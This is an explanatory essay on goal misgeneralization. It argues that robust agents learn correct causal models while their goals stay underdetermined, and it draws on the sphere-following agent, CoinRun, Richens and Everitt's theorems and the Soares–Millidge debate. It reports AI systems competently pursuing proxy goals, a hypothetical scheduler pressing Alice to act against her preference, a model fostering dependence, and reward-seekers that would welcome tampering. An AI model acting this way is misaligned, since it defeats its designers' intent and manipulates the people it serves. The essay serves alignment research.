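# Why causally correct world models leave an AI agent's goal underdetermined

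## What it means for an agent to have a correct model and an undetermined goal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training method makes high-scoring actions more likely. An agent that becomes broadly competent this way has usually learned a good deal about how its surroundings work. Researchers call this knowledge a world model, or a causal model, when it covers which variables affect which, well enough to predict what happens if something outside changes one of them. Competence also requires a goal, an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, but training guarantees less about the agent's goal than about its knowledge. An agent can correctly understand what causes what and still pursue something its designers never wanted, because its training scores were consistent with more than one goal.

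DeepMind researchers produced an example while trying to build an agent that could learn from others on the spot (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*). They placed the agent in a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and a few coloured spheres, and rewarded it for visiting the spheres in a particular cyclic order. The simulation drew a new order at random for every episode and did not reveal it. Entering the right next sphere earned +1, and entering a wrong one earned −1. With five spheres, a blind guess at the order succeeds one time in twelve (the reverse order also counts), so an agent searching alone will usually lose reward for wrong guesses. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order walked the route, but vanished from view at random moments. The agent learned to follow the expert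 and to keep repeating the route once the expert had gone.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the finished agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent still got over the terrain and around the obstacles with ease. It also still followed its partner, collecting one penalty after another and scoring far worse than random behaviour would have. Its own past reward was among the things it could observe, so the bad news reached it each time. Nor had anyone paid it to follow, since the reward depended only on the agent's own visits. (The training method did include an extra term that pushed the agent's memory to keep track of where the partner was. Without that term the agent failed to learn from the expert, but the term gave no credit for walking the same way.)

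The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The *training reward* is the score that shaped this policy, here the +1s and −1s. A *utility function* also assigns scores to outcomes, but it is used to express a goal, and the utility function that best describes a trained agent need not match the reward that trained it. The designers' *intended goal* was for the agent to visit the spheres in the correct order. Copying the partner's route was a *proxy*, a different goal that also earned high reward in training. The arrival of the anti-expert was a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and after it, copying the partner no longer achieved the intended goal.

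Shah and colleagues call what happened *goal misgeneralization* and define it by behaviour. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, with no further tuning, as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold under the new conditions: the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything.

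A failure of capability looks different. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that stands still or blunders about usually ends the episode with 0 or 1 points, while one that competently follows an anti-expert ends far below zero. *Specification gaming* is also a different failure, because it requires a flaw in the designers' reward for the agent to exploit, and the reward in the sphere game was correct throughout.

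*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reports some of the best-known game experiments on this problem, draws a rough correspondence between capabilities and understanding how the environment behaves, and between goals and the reward function.

The sphere agent does not fit that split perfectly, because its goal may have been right and its beliefs wrong. It may have wanted to follow the correct order and assumed that its partners knew it. Bhoopchand and colleagues found its behaviour unsurprising, because it had met only near-perfect experts in training. A behavioural definition cannot rule out this reading, although it becomes less plausible with every penalty that the agent observes and ignores. Shah and colleagues offer a clearer, hypothetical case. Before the pandemic, an AI scheduler learns to arrange Alice's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. When the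 pandemic comes, it knows that Alice now prefers video calls, but it books the restaurant anyway and tries to persuade her to go. The scheduler has correct knowledge but pursues the wrong goal, which is the combination that matters here.

### A small causal diagram

Making "correct model" precise takes a little machinery. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use causal Bayesian networks. Such a network consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. The nodes of the graph are variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects without ever forming a loop. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities once the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) are known. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

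$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

An *intervention* changes one of these rules from outside and leaves the others alone. The most drastic kind, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the fixed value x. A milder kind replaces it with a new rule, for instance one that adds noise to the variable. The network counts as causal if changing the rules in this way gives the right answer for every intervention. This is a much stronger test than matching the observed frequencies, because a graph with an arrow from X to Y and one with the arrow reversed can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions for Y when someone sets X.

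A *causal influence diagram* adds a decision-maker to the network. It has chance nodes for the environment, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for the scores. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses such diagrams to work out what a given objective encourages an agent to do. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses. A decision node has no rule for setting its value until the agent's policy supplies one.

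The sphere game, squeezed into a single decision, needs four nodes:

- The *correct order* is a chance node with no parents.
- The *partner's route* is a chance node with an arrow from the correct order, because the scripted expert knows the order.
- The *agent's route* is the decision node, with an arrow from the partner's route, because the agent can watch the partner.
- The *reward* is the utility node. It has arrows from the correct order and from the agent's route, because it compares the two.

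The diagram has no arrow from the partner's route to the reward. It leaves out the rewards that the real agent sees along the way. Introducing the anti-expert is then an intervention that changes only one rule, from "the partner takes the correct order" to "the partner takes a wrong order".

If an agent follows its partner, the partner's route is a cause of the agent's reward, but only through the agent's own route. Sending the partner somewhere else changes where the agent goes, which changes the reward. If we hold the agent's route and the correct order fixed, changing the partner's route has no effect on the reward.

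*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard terms for this. The *total effect* of one variable on another is how the second changes when someone sets the first and lets everything in between respond, as in a randomized trial. The *direct effect* is how the second changes when everything else stays fixed. The partner's route therefore has a total effect on the reward but no direct effect. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely, so its total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. Its direct effect does not depend on that, so it carries over from one population to another. Similarly, visiting the spheres in the correct order earns reward with any partner, but copying the partner earns reward only as long as the partner is right.

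The partner's own score is a *non-causal correlate* of the agent's reward. The two rise together in training because both players visit the same correct spheres, but giving the partner ten extra points would not change the agent's reward. The partner's route, by contrast, is a *genuine cause* of the reward for an agent that follows, because intervening to change the route changes the reward. Non-causal correlates do mislead real systems. Shah and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to report cancer when the photograph contained a ruler. Placing a ruler beside a mole does not cause a tumour, and a learner that modelled this correctly would stop relying on rulers.

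Understanding the causes helps less when the unwanted behavior really does produce reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommendation system whose designers want it to earn clicks by showing people posts that interest them. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing users' opinions. A system rewarded for clicks gets credit for the total effect, so even an exact model of both pathways would give it no reason to leave people's opinions alone.

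### The argument

With these distinctions in place, four premises carry the argument:

1. An agent that performs well under a sufficiently wide range of distribution shifts must have learned a correct causal model of its environment, or a close approximation to one.
2. A correct causal model can serve any utility function defined over its variables. It predicts what each action would lead to, and it can make those predictions for one goal as well as for another.
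3. Training reward constrains an agent's goal only in the conditions that training included. If two utility functions call for the same behaviour in all of those conditions, the reward does not distinguish between them.
4. The intended goal and a proxy can both be genuine causes of reward in those conditions.

An agent can therefore have a perfect training record and a correct causal model, including a correct account of what causes its reward, while its goal remains undetermined.

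Premises 1 and 2 rest on theorems by Richens and Everitt. Premise 1 doesn't specify whose utility function measures the agent's performance. An agent that follows an anti-expert does badly by the designers' utility function but very well by the proxy's. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the theorem behind this premise takes the utility function as given and fixed. So the theorem connects competence to knowledge but doesn't establish where the goal came from.

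The four-node diagram can be used to check Premise 2. Suppose one utility function awards a point when the agent's route matches the correct order, and another awards a point when it matches the partner's route. Both are functions of variables already in the model. As long as the partner is always right, they give every outcome the same score, and an agent maximizing either one takes the same route. Now suppose the partner is the anti-expert and the agent's model is flawless. An agent with the first utility function sees that the partner is wrong and takes the correct route instead. An agent with the second also sees that the partner is wrong and correctly predicts that following will lose it a point of reward, but it still follows, and no improvement to its model would change that.

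Friedl and colleagues call the situation in premise 3 goal-environment ambiguity, or goal ambiguity for short. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if, under every training distribution, both make the same set of policies optimal. They then prove a lemma about training methods that might return any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a utility function that diverges badly from it outside training, such a method may return an agent that pursues the divergent function under new conditions.

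In real training, two goals seldom earn exactly the same reward. The expert bots in the sphere game followed simple heuristics and did not always find the most efficient path, so an agent pursuing only reward could gain by learning to do without them. On flat ground with four spheres and no obstacles, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the agent first learn to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error, at which point it hardly needed the expert. The researchers wanted an agent that learns from others, so they made the tasks harder as it improved. Gradually enlarging the world was enough to eliminate the independent phase. The agent that later followed the anti-expert had trained on varied terrain, with obstacles and with partners that moved at different speeds and came and went, but never with a partner that was wrong about the order. Training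 can therefore favor a proxy that earns nearly as much as the intended goal in the conditions the designers happened to vary, if the proxy is easier to learn.

Premise 4 relies most on causal concepts. A proxy like the ruler in the photograph only accompanies reward, and an agent with a correct causal model could recognize that. But if a wandering agent is made to follow the expert in training, its reward goes up. An agent that concludes "following brings reward" has made no causal mistake, and neither has one that concludes "visiting the spheres in the correct order brings reward", because both statements are true of the training environment.

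An agent whose goal is underdetermined may still learn the intended one. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may return the wrong agent, but they assume that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real networks and training procedures tend towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This *inductive bias* may favour the intended goal in a given case. Shah and colleagues state that their account does not predict which goal an agent will learn. Only experiments can show how often agents learn the wrong one.

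One reply to the argument is that a capable agent can arrive at the intended goal through *causal reward attribution*, working out which features or actions caused a reward and discarding those that only accompanied it. Another is that developers can settle the goal through *interventional diversity*, changing the training environment in so many ways that the candidate goals require different behaviour and only pursuing the intended one keeps earning high reward.

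## A theorem that robust agents learn causal models, and what it assumes about the goal

The premise that an agent needs a correct causal model to perform well under changed conditions is a mathematical result, so we can check its exact assumptions. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to find out what difference it makes. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases, how the diseases produce symptoms, and so on.

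Researchers already knew that a correct causal model is enough for this kind of adaptation, but not whether an agent needs one. Neural networks often cope with new conditions without built-in causal reasoning, so some other inductive bias might have been enough. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, whatever its architecture or training.

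### The three theorems

The changes in question are *local interventions*. A local intervention takes whatever value a variable would have had and turns it into another value by a fixed rule f, without looking at any other variable. Fixing the variable at one value is an example. So is moving an object a metre to the left, or swapping yes for no. In symbols, the variable's new probabilities are

$$P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i;\sigma)=\sum_{v_i':\,f(v_i')=v_i}P(v_i' \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

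where σ stands for the intervention. A *mixture* chooses among several local interventions at random, with given probabilities. Adding noise to a variable, for instance, is a mixture of many small shifts.

Richens and Everitt leave out more general interventions to avoid circularity. A general intervention can make a variable depend on new causes, and the graph determines which new causes are possible. If Y already causes X, for example, making Y depend on X would create a loop. Allowing general interventions would therefore presuppose the graph that the argument is meant to recover.

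Theorem 1 is about perfect agents, meaning agents that have an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on their environment. For almost all decision problems that meet two conditions (discussed below), those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all *ancestors* of the utility. Ancestors are the variables that affect the utility, directly or through other variables, including any that matter only because the agent can see them. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but drawing a problem's numbers from any smooth distribution has zero probability of producing one. In one exception, a variable changes only the spread of the utility and never its average, so no choice ever depends on it.

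Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. An agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret stays at or below δ under every intervention σ,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

then its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink to zero as δ does, and for small δ they grow in proportion to it.

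Conversely, by Theorem 3, anyone who has the correct causal model can work out an optimal policy for *any* utility function defined over the environment's variables, under any intervention. If the model is slightly wrong, the resulting policies have slight regret, again in proportion to the error.

Together, the theorems imply that an agent that is robust for one utility function has learned enough to do well under any other utility function over the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how narrow training objectives produce broad competence.

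### How an observer can recover the model from choices

The proof depends on the points at which an agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a two-variable example whose numbers can be used for a faulty lamp.

An agent guesses whether the lamp in another room is lit or dark, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The lamp is dark with probability 0.7 when the wall switch is off and 0.1 when it is on. The agent knows these probabilities but can see neither the lamp nor the switch. An observer wants to learn the probabilities. The observer knows the scoring rule, can announce interventions to the agent, and can hear its guesses.

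The observer first announces that someone will turn the switch off. The agent guesses "dark", so the observer learns only that darkness is more likely than not. To get an exact number, the observer then announces a mixture. With probability q, someone turns the switch off and leaves the lamp alone. With probability 1 − q, someone forces the lamp to be lit. The agent's expected scores are now

$$\text{“dark”}: 0.7q \qquad\qquad \text{“lit”}: 0.3q+(1-q)=1-0.7q$$

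"Dark" is the better guess when q is above 5/7, and "lit" is better when q is below it. The observer finds this threshold by trying many values of q and seeing where the agent changes its guess. The two guesses are equally good there, so the observer solves pq = 1 − pq, where p is the unknown probability of darkness, and gets p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

When the observer repeats the procedure with the switch turned on and a forced dark lamp as the alternative, the guess changes at q = 5/9. This implies that the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 and dark with probability 0.1. Turning the switch on therefore lowers the probability of darkness from 0.7 to 0.1, so the observer can draw an arrow from switch to lamp. The model cannot also contain an arrow from lamp to switch, because the two arrows would form a loop. In larger networks, the observer changes one variable while holding all the others fixed,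 so any difference must come from a direct arrow rather than an indirect path.

The observer still does not know how often the switch is on when nobody interferes with it. Suppose the observer leaves the switch alone, mixes in a forced dark lamp, and finds that the agent's guess changes at q = 5/6. This means that the lamp is normally lit with probability 0.6. If s is the probability that the switch is on, then 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6, so s = 0.5, which completes the model. Richens and Everitt's full proof works backward in the same way, from the variables that directly determine the score to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. The only variable the observer ever sees is the agent's decision.

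Regret makes the observer's estimate of p less precise. An agent that may lose up to 0.05 points per guess can change its guess anywhere between q ≈ 0.68 and q = 0.75, which puts the estimate between 0.67 and 0.74. That is still precise enough to show that the switch affects the lamp. But if the switch only moved the probability of darkness from 0.70 to 0.68, the observer could not distinguish its effect from the agent's errors. The graph that Richens and Everitt recover from an imperfect agent may therefore lack some weak arrows, although it never contains false ones. They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments of about this size, with two hidden binary variables and a binary decision, to see how the errors in the graph depend on regret.

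### The conditions, and two extensions

One of the two conditions on the decision problem is *domain dependence*, which means that some change in the environment must change the best policy. If one policy were best in every environment, an agent could follow it without learning anything about its environment.

The other condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that affect its score. Guessing about a lamp meets this condition, as does ordinary image classification or price prediction. Most reinforcement learning does not meet it. In the sphere game, for example, each move changes which spheres the agent can reach next. Richens and Everitt thought that the condition mainly simplified the proofs and that the result would hold without it.

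The theorem also requires a lot of robustness, since the agent has to cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model, but they do not prove this. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that can handle unannounced changes can also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed commentary on the proof, objects that real agents find out about changes through senses that are themselves part of the world, while the agent in the theorem learns about them through a channel outside the causal graph. Both points seem right. Without an announcement, the lamp guesser could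 not notice that someone had forced the lamp on, so it could not adapt. Few real agents can come close to meeting the theorem's condition for changes they cannot detect.

The same commentary calls the phrase "world model" misleading. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies, so the policies contain the same information as the model. This does not imply that the agent has an internal component that stores the model and consults it. The commentary compares the result to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which an observer can derive a utility function from a person's consistent choices between gambles. That theorem does not imply that the person has a utility function stored in their head.

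Two lines of work from 2025 extend the result to agents that act on their surroundings. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that a robust agent must still have learned the causal model when its decisions affect the environment. Their workshop version gives the example of an AI that controls a lawn sprinkler. The AI knows the month, and therefore how likely rain is, and it gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects its score partly by changing whether the grass is wet, which the original theorem assumed does not happen.

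This generality depends on other assumptions. The agent must be optimal, because the result does not yet cover agents with some regret. The observer must already know which variables the agent's decision affects directly, and with what probabilities, so the algorithm takes this part of the model as an input rather than recovering it. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method works for tasks that unfold over time and for environments with several agents. One robust agent can be enough for an observer to recover the full model and then work out optimal policies for the other agents too, so knowledge that one agent acquired for its own purposes can serve somebody else's.

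Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent receives a goal as an input, in the form of a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. It must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. One of their examples is a maintenance robot whose task is either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer. If the robot goes looking for the engineer, an observer can infer that the repair was less likely to succeed. By posing many either-or goals of this kind, the observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

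$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 for goals of up to 10 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 100 steps. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to pursue long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can extract nothing useful from an agent that is only good at achieving things in the next step.

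All of these results take the goal as given. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume a fully specified utility function. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal and assume it pursues that goal competently. The observer in the lamp example needed the scoring rule to infer a probability from a change of guess.

### Robust for which utility?

This makes the theorem hard to use in an argument about goal misgeneralization. Suppose U is the intended utility function. Applied to U, the theorem covers only agents with low regret for U under every intervention. Such agents do what their designers want in all those conditions, so by definition they have not misgeneralized. As originally stated, the theorem therefore never applies to an agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues the wrong goal.

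The argument needs a version of the theorem which says that if an agent has low regret for *some* utility function under every mixture of local interventions, then it has learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect that utility function. The proof is the same, with the agent's own utility function in place of the designers'. Domain dependence matters more in this version because it excludes cases that would otherwise make the theorem false. For example, if a utility function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is optimal, so any agent is "robust" for it.

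The lamp example can show how one causal model serves two utility functions. Suppose the agent can now see the switch but not the lamp, and its designers reward it for guessing whether the lamp is lit. Its goal could be to match the lamp, as intended, or to match the switch, by guessing "lit" when the switch is on and "dark" when it is off. Now suppose there are two agents, one with each goal, and both have the complete causal model. Someone then rewires the lamp so that it is lit exactly when it would have been dark, and both agents know about the change.

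| Wiring | Switch | Best guess for matching the lamp | Best guess for matching the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Dark | Dark |
| Normal | On | Lit | Lit |
| Inverted | Off | Lit | Dark |
| Inverted | On | Dark | Lit |

With normal wiring, both agents behave identically and earn an average reward of 0.8. The same policy is best for both goals even though the lamp disagrees with the switch a fifth of the time, because the agent cannot tell when they disagree. After the rewiring, the lamp-matcher reverses its guesses and still averages 0.8. The switch-matcher keeps guessing as before and averages 0.2. Its regret is 0.6 by the designers' utility function and zero by its own.

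Both agents in this example were given the complete model, but the switch-matcher would not have needed to learn it. An agent that can see the switch and only wants to match it can follow one simple rule in every environment. Domain dependence therefore fails, and the restated theorem does not imply that such an agent knows anything about lamps. The sphere agent may be a similar case. If success means following a visible partner, a policy of following it works wherever the partner goes and does not require a model of how the partner relates to the correct order.

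The restated theorem therefore guarantees that the agent knows what is causally upstream of its actual goal, which may not include what its designers care about. The guarantee is much stronger if the proxy is *downstream* of the intended variable. Suppose that designers want reports on the position of a hidden switch but check the reports by looking at the lamp. An agent that learns to predict the lamp robustly has to know how the switch affects it, and therefore knows everything it would need to report on the switch. Proxies that involve a human judge probably often have this form, since the facts influence the judge's opinion. An agent with an upstream proxy may also understand the intended goal, but it will have learned this some other way, such as by training on many different tasks.

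### Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

The restated theorem raises a practical difficulty, because an observer who does not know the agent's utility function cannot infer its beliefs from its choices alone. Richens and colleagues describe three related inference problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method infers the model from a policy and a goal. Each starts from two of the three, so an observer who has only the policy cannot use these methods to identify the model or the goal.

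Suppose that the lamp guesser values a correct "dark" at u₁ and a correct "lit" at u₂, and the observer knows neither number. When someone turns the switch off, the agent guesses "dark" if

$$p\,u_1 > (1-p)\,u_2$$

so its choice depends only on how these two products of probability and utility compare. An agent that thinks darkness unlikely but cares a great deal about spotting it will make the same guess as one that thinks darkness likely and cares equally about both. Observing the exact point of indifference does not resolve this. The change of guess at q = 5/7 is what the observer would see if p is 0.7 and the two values are equal, but it is also what the observer would see if p is 0.6 and a correct "dark" is worth a third more than a correct "lit".

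Interventions whose results are already certain can separate the agent's values from its beliefs. The observer can announce that someone will force the lamp dark with probability m and force it to be lit otherwise. The wiring then has no effect on the lamp, so the agent's beliefs about the wiring no longer matter. If the agent is indifferent at m = 1/2, it values both correct guesses equally, and if it is indifferent at m = 3/7, it values a correct "dark" a third more. The observer can then use these values to calculate p from the earlier choices. The same kind of intervention would expose a switch-matcher, because its guesses would not respond to the lamp. Researchers who try to identify rewards from behaviour in several environments rely on a related idea.

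This helps an observer find out what goal a trained agent has, provided the goal concerns variables the observer has thought to change. Some parts of a utility function will still stay hidden. An agent may care about the weather, for example, but this won't affect its choices if none of its decisions affect or depend on the weather. The result also doesn't help predict which goal training will produce. An observer can use interventions after training to tell the lamp-matcher from the switch-matcher, but those interventions can influence the agent's goal only if the designers include them in training, with rewards attached.

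### Does knowing the reward settle the goal?

One objection is that a complete causal model of the training environment includes the reward, so an agent with such a model would understand what earns points and why. In the lamp example, it would know that points depend on the lamp and not on the switch. The objection concludes that the agent must therefore know what it is supposed to do.

It could know this and still do something else, just as an agent with a flawless model can foresee the penalty for following the anti-expert and follow it anyway. If we add a variable for the points to the lamp model, with arrows from the lamp and from the agent's guess, then by Theorem 3 the same model yields optimal policies for earning points, for matching the lamp and for matching the switch. Including the reward in the model therefore adds a candidate goal, getting reward for its own sake, without eliminating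 the others.

A better version of the objection is that training favours agents that use what they know. An agent that knows what earns reward and acts on that knowledge should outscore one that doesn't, provided that acting on it changes the agent's behaviour. With normal wiring it doesn't, so the lamp-matcher, the switch-matcher and the reward-seeker all get the same score, and training does not favour any of them. Even if training did produce a pure reward-seeker, the designers wanted an agent that reports on the lamp, and a reward-seeker's goal would be met just as well if someone tampered with the scoring device to award it points. It is also unclear what such an agent would do after training, when there are no more points to earn. The theorem does not settle this, because Richens and Everitt do not treat removing a variable as an intervention.

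Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) remark in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a better transition model, which predicts how actions change the state of the world, can make goal misgeneralization worse. An agent that plans with such a model but judges the results by the wrong standard will find more effective ways of getting the wrong results. The sphere agent's skilful pursuit of a bad partner is a mild example.

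People are the usual example of minds that understand what shaped them without adopting it as a goal. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), points out that natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and so gave them a taste for food and sex. Their descendants eventually worked out the theory of genetic fitness, but they invented condoms and kept their existing desires instead of trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible.

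Commenters on Soares's essay raise several objections to this example. One argues that humans are among the most successful species ever by any measure of genetic fitness, and that many nobles consciously planned to further their bloodlines. Another notes that evolution selects whole behavioural policies, whereas an AI system may learn its world model and its reward function separately, which should help its goals generalize somewhat better. These are reasonable doubts about using evolution to predict what AI training will do, but the example still establishes the more limited point that a mind can accurately represent the process that selected it without sharing that process's "goal".

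### Whether errors in goals get corrected

The argument so far shows only that a correct model is compatible with many goals. Soares makes the stronger claim that as AI systems become more capable, their competence will carry over to new situations but their good behaviour will not. He describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well". Systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many kinds of training, so they tend to end up with similar abilities even if they start in different places. But in his account, what a system is trying to achieve is a free parameter, and no comparable force pulls the system's goal toward what the designers want. Richens and Everitt's theorems similarly show that robustness for any of a wide range of utility functions leads to an accurate model of the relevant causes, but leaves the choice of utility function open.

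Soares says little about what creates the pull. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, offers a mechanism. Suppose an accident in the training data leads a model to believe that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. The model later relies on this belief while writing code to simulate a suspension bridge. The code fails or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly, so the model looks for the mistake and stops relying on the belief. It does this without help from its trainers, because false beliefs get in the way of whatever it is trying to do.

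Suppose a flaw in the training data leads a model to value being nice, but also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice this, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants. When a bridge fails, the failure can expose a false belief about how to build one, but nothing similar would show the model that an unintended goal is a mistake. It might conclude that it dislikes the craving for dependence, or that it dislikes being nice. It could want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

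This explains well why accurate knowledge doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but the explanation has limits. Experience corrects only the beliefs that affect what the agent is doing, so the switch-matcher could hold absurd beliefs about the lamp forever. People can also partly correct an agent's goals while they are watching it. For example, a developer who sees a model encouraging dependence can train it again. The difference between how beliefs and goals are corrected is greatest when an agent acts on its own and nobody can evaluate the results.

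Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). His main point is that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, just as recognizing a good novel is easier than writing one. Human writing is full of discussion about what people value, so a model trained on it learns a detailed representation of human values largely as a by-product. Learning to act effectively in a complicated world over a long period is much harder. If so, a system should still understand human values in situations where it can no longer act effectively.

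The two positions are less opposed than they look. Millidge's argument makes it plausible that an advanced system will *know* what people value. By itself, that knowledge is just part of the world model, and the reply to the objection about reward applies to it too. But it can affect goals through inductive bias. If the model already represents human values well, training may need only a small adjustment to make the system act on them, whereas a strange proxy might take more work to build. That would favour the intended goal over others that fit the training data. It is an empirical question how large this advantage is, and whether equally convenient representations of bad proxies (such as "what the rater will approve of") are also available. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a mostly pessimistic review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the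 AI does autonomously and how much under supervision.

Experiments have so far tested only parts of this. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model an extra phase of training on either aligned or misaligned documents. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests that resembled the training material, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or acted as an agent, the choice made no substantial difference. This counts against the hope that good values, once taught, will spread by themselves to every situation. However, it only weakly supports Soares, because the effect of the misaligned documents faded too.

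## Game-playing agents that chased the wrong object

Experiments in small video games gave the first evidence that an agent can keep its skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong goal. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) built four experiments from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that researchers use to test agents on levels they have never seen. An expanded version with more measurements came out a year later as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

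The agents trained on 100,000 software-generated levels, too many for them to succeed by memorizing moves. An agent sees one frame of pixels at a time and has no memory of earlier frames. It also stops learning before the test begins. The sphere agent could observe the penalties it was collecting, but a game agent has no way to notice that it has missed its reward.

### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. Koch and colleagues then tested the agent with the coin moved to a random place it could still reach. The agent dodged the enemies as well as before, but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

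The agent did pick up some coins because they lay in its path. As a baseline for these accidental pickups, the researchers measured how often it ran into an invisible coin. They also tested a CoinRun agent that other people had trained and published, and it ran past the coins too.

In training, the coin and the end of the level were always together, so the agent had no evidence about which of them mattered. A human player would guess the coin, but only because coins in games are usually worth having. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but reply that this is what makes the problem hard. Realistic tasks are full of things that reliably accompany success during training and may stop doing so later.

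A small change to the training levels was enough to separate the two goals. Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the levels. Agents trained at 2% ran past the coin much less often than those trained at 0%, even though ignoring it completely would have lost them the reward in at most one training level in fifty. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level. Their agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including in places where it had never seen one.

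The 2% figure does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and found that ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of them and about 1% in the third. The share a designer needs therefore depends on the game and on how attractive the proxy is, and neither is easy to know in advance. The researchers also tested a method that seeks out the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and it usually needed fewer revealing levels.

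The game rewards the agent for touching the coin, so the reward depends on where both of them are. As long as the coin lies at the right end, sending the agent there produces the reward, and stopping it halfway prevents the reward. Running right, the proxy, therefore caused reward in training, and an agent that believed so was correct about every level it had met. If someone moves the coin to the middle, the agent may still touch it on the way, but reaching the right end makes no further difference to the reward. Once the coin can move, being at the right end is a non-causal correlate that accompanied the reward in training only because the level generator kept putting the coin there.

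An agent could know this only if its model represented that the coin's position can change independently of the level's layout, which it had no opportunity to learn in training. An agent can also pursue the goal "keep moving right" in any level without knowing anything about coins, much as the switch-matcher doesn't need to know anything about lamps.

### One network, two proxies

The 2022 version of the paper examined the CoinRun agent more closely and found a conflict between the two outputs its network was trained to produce. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. The critic never chooses moves, so the actor can learn behavior that scores poorly by the critic's estimates.

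To find out what the critic had learned to value, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to have learned to associate the wall at the end of the level with reward.

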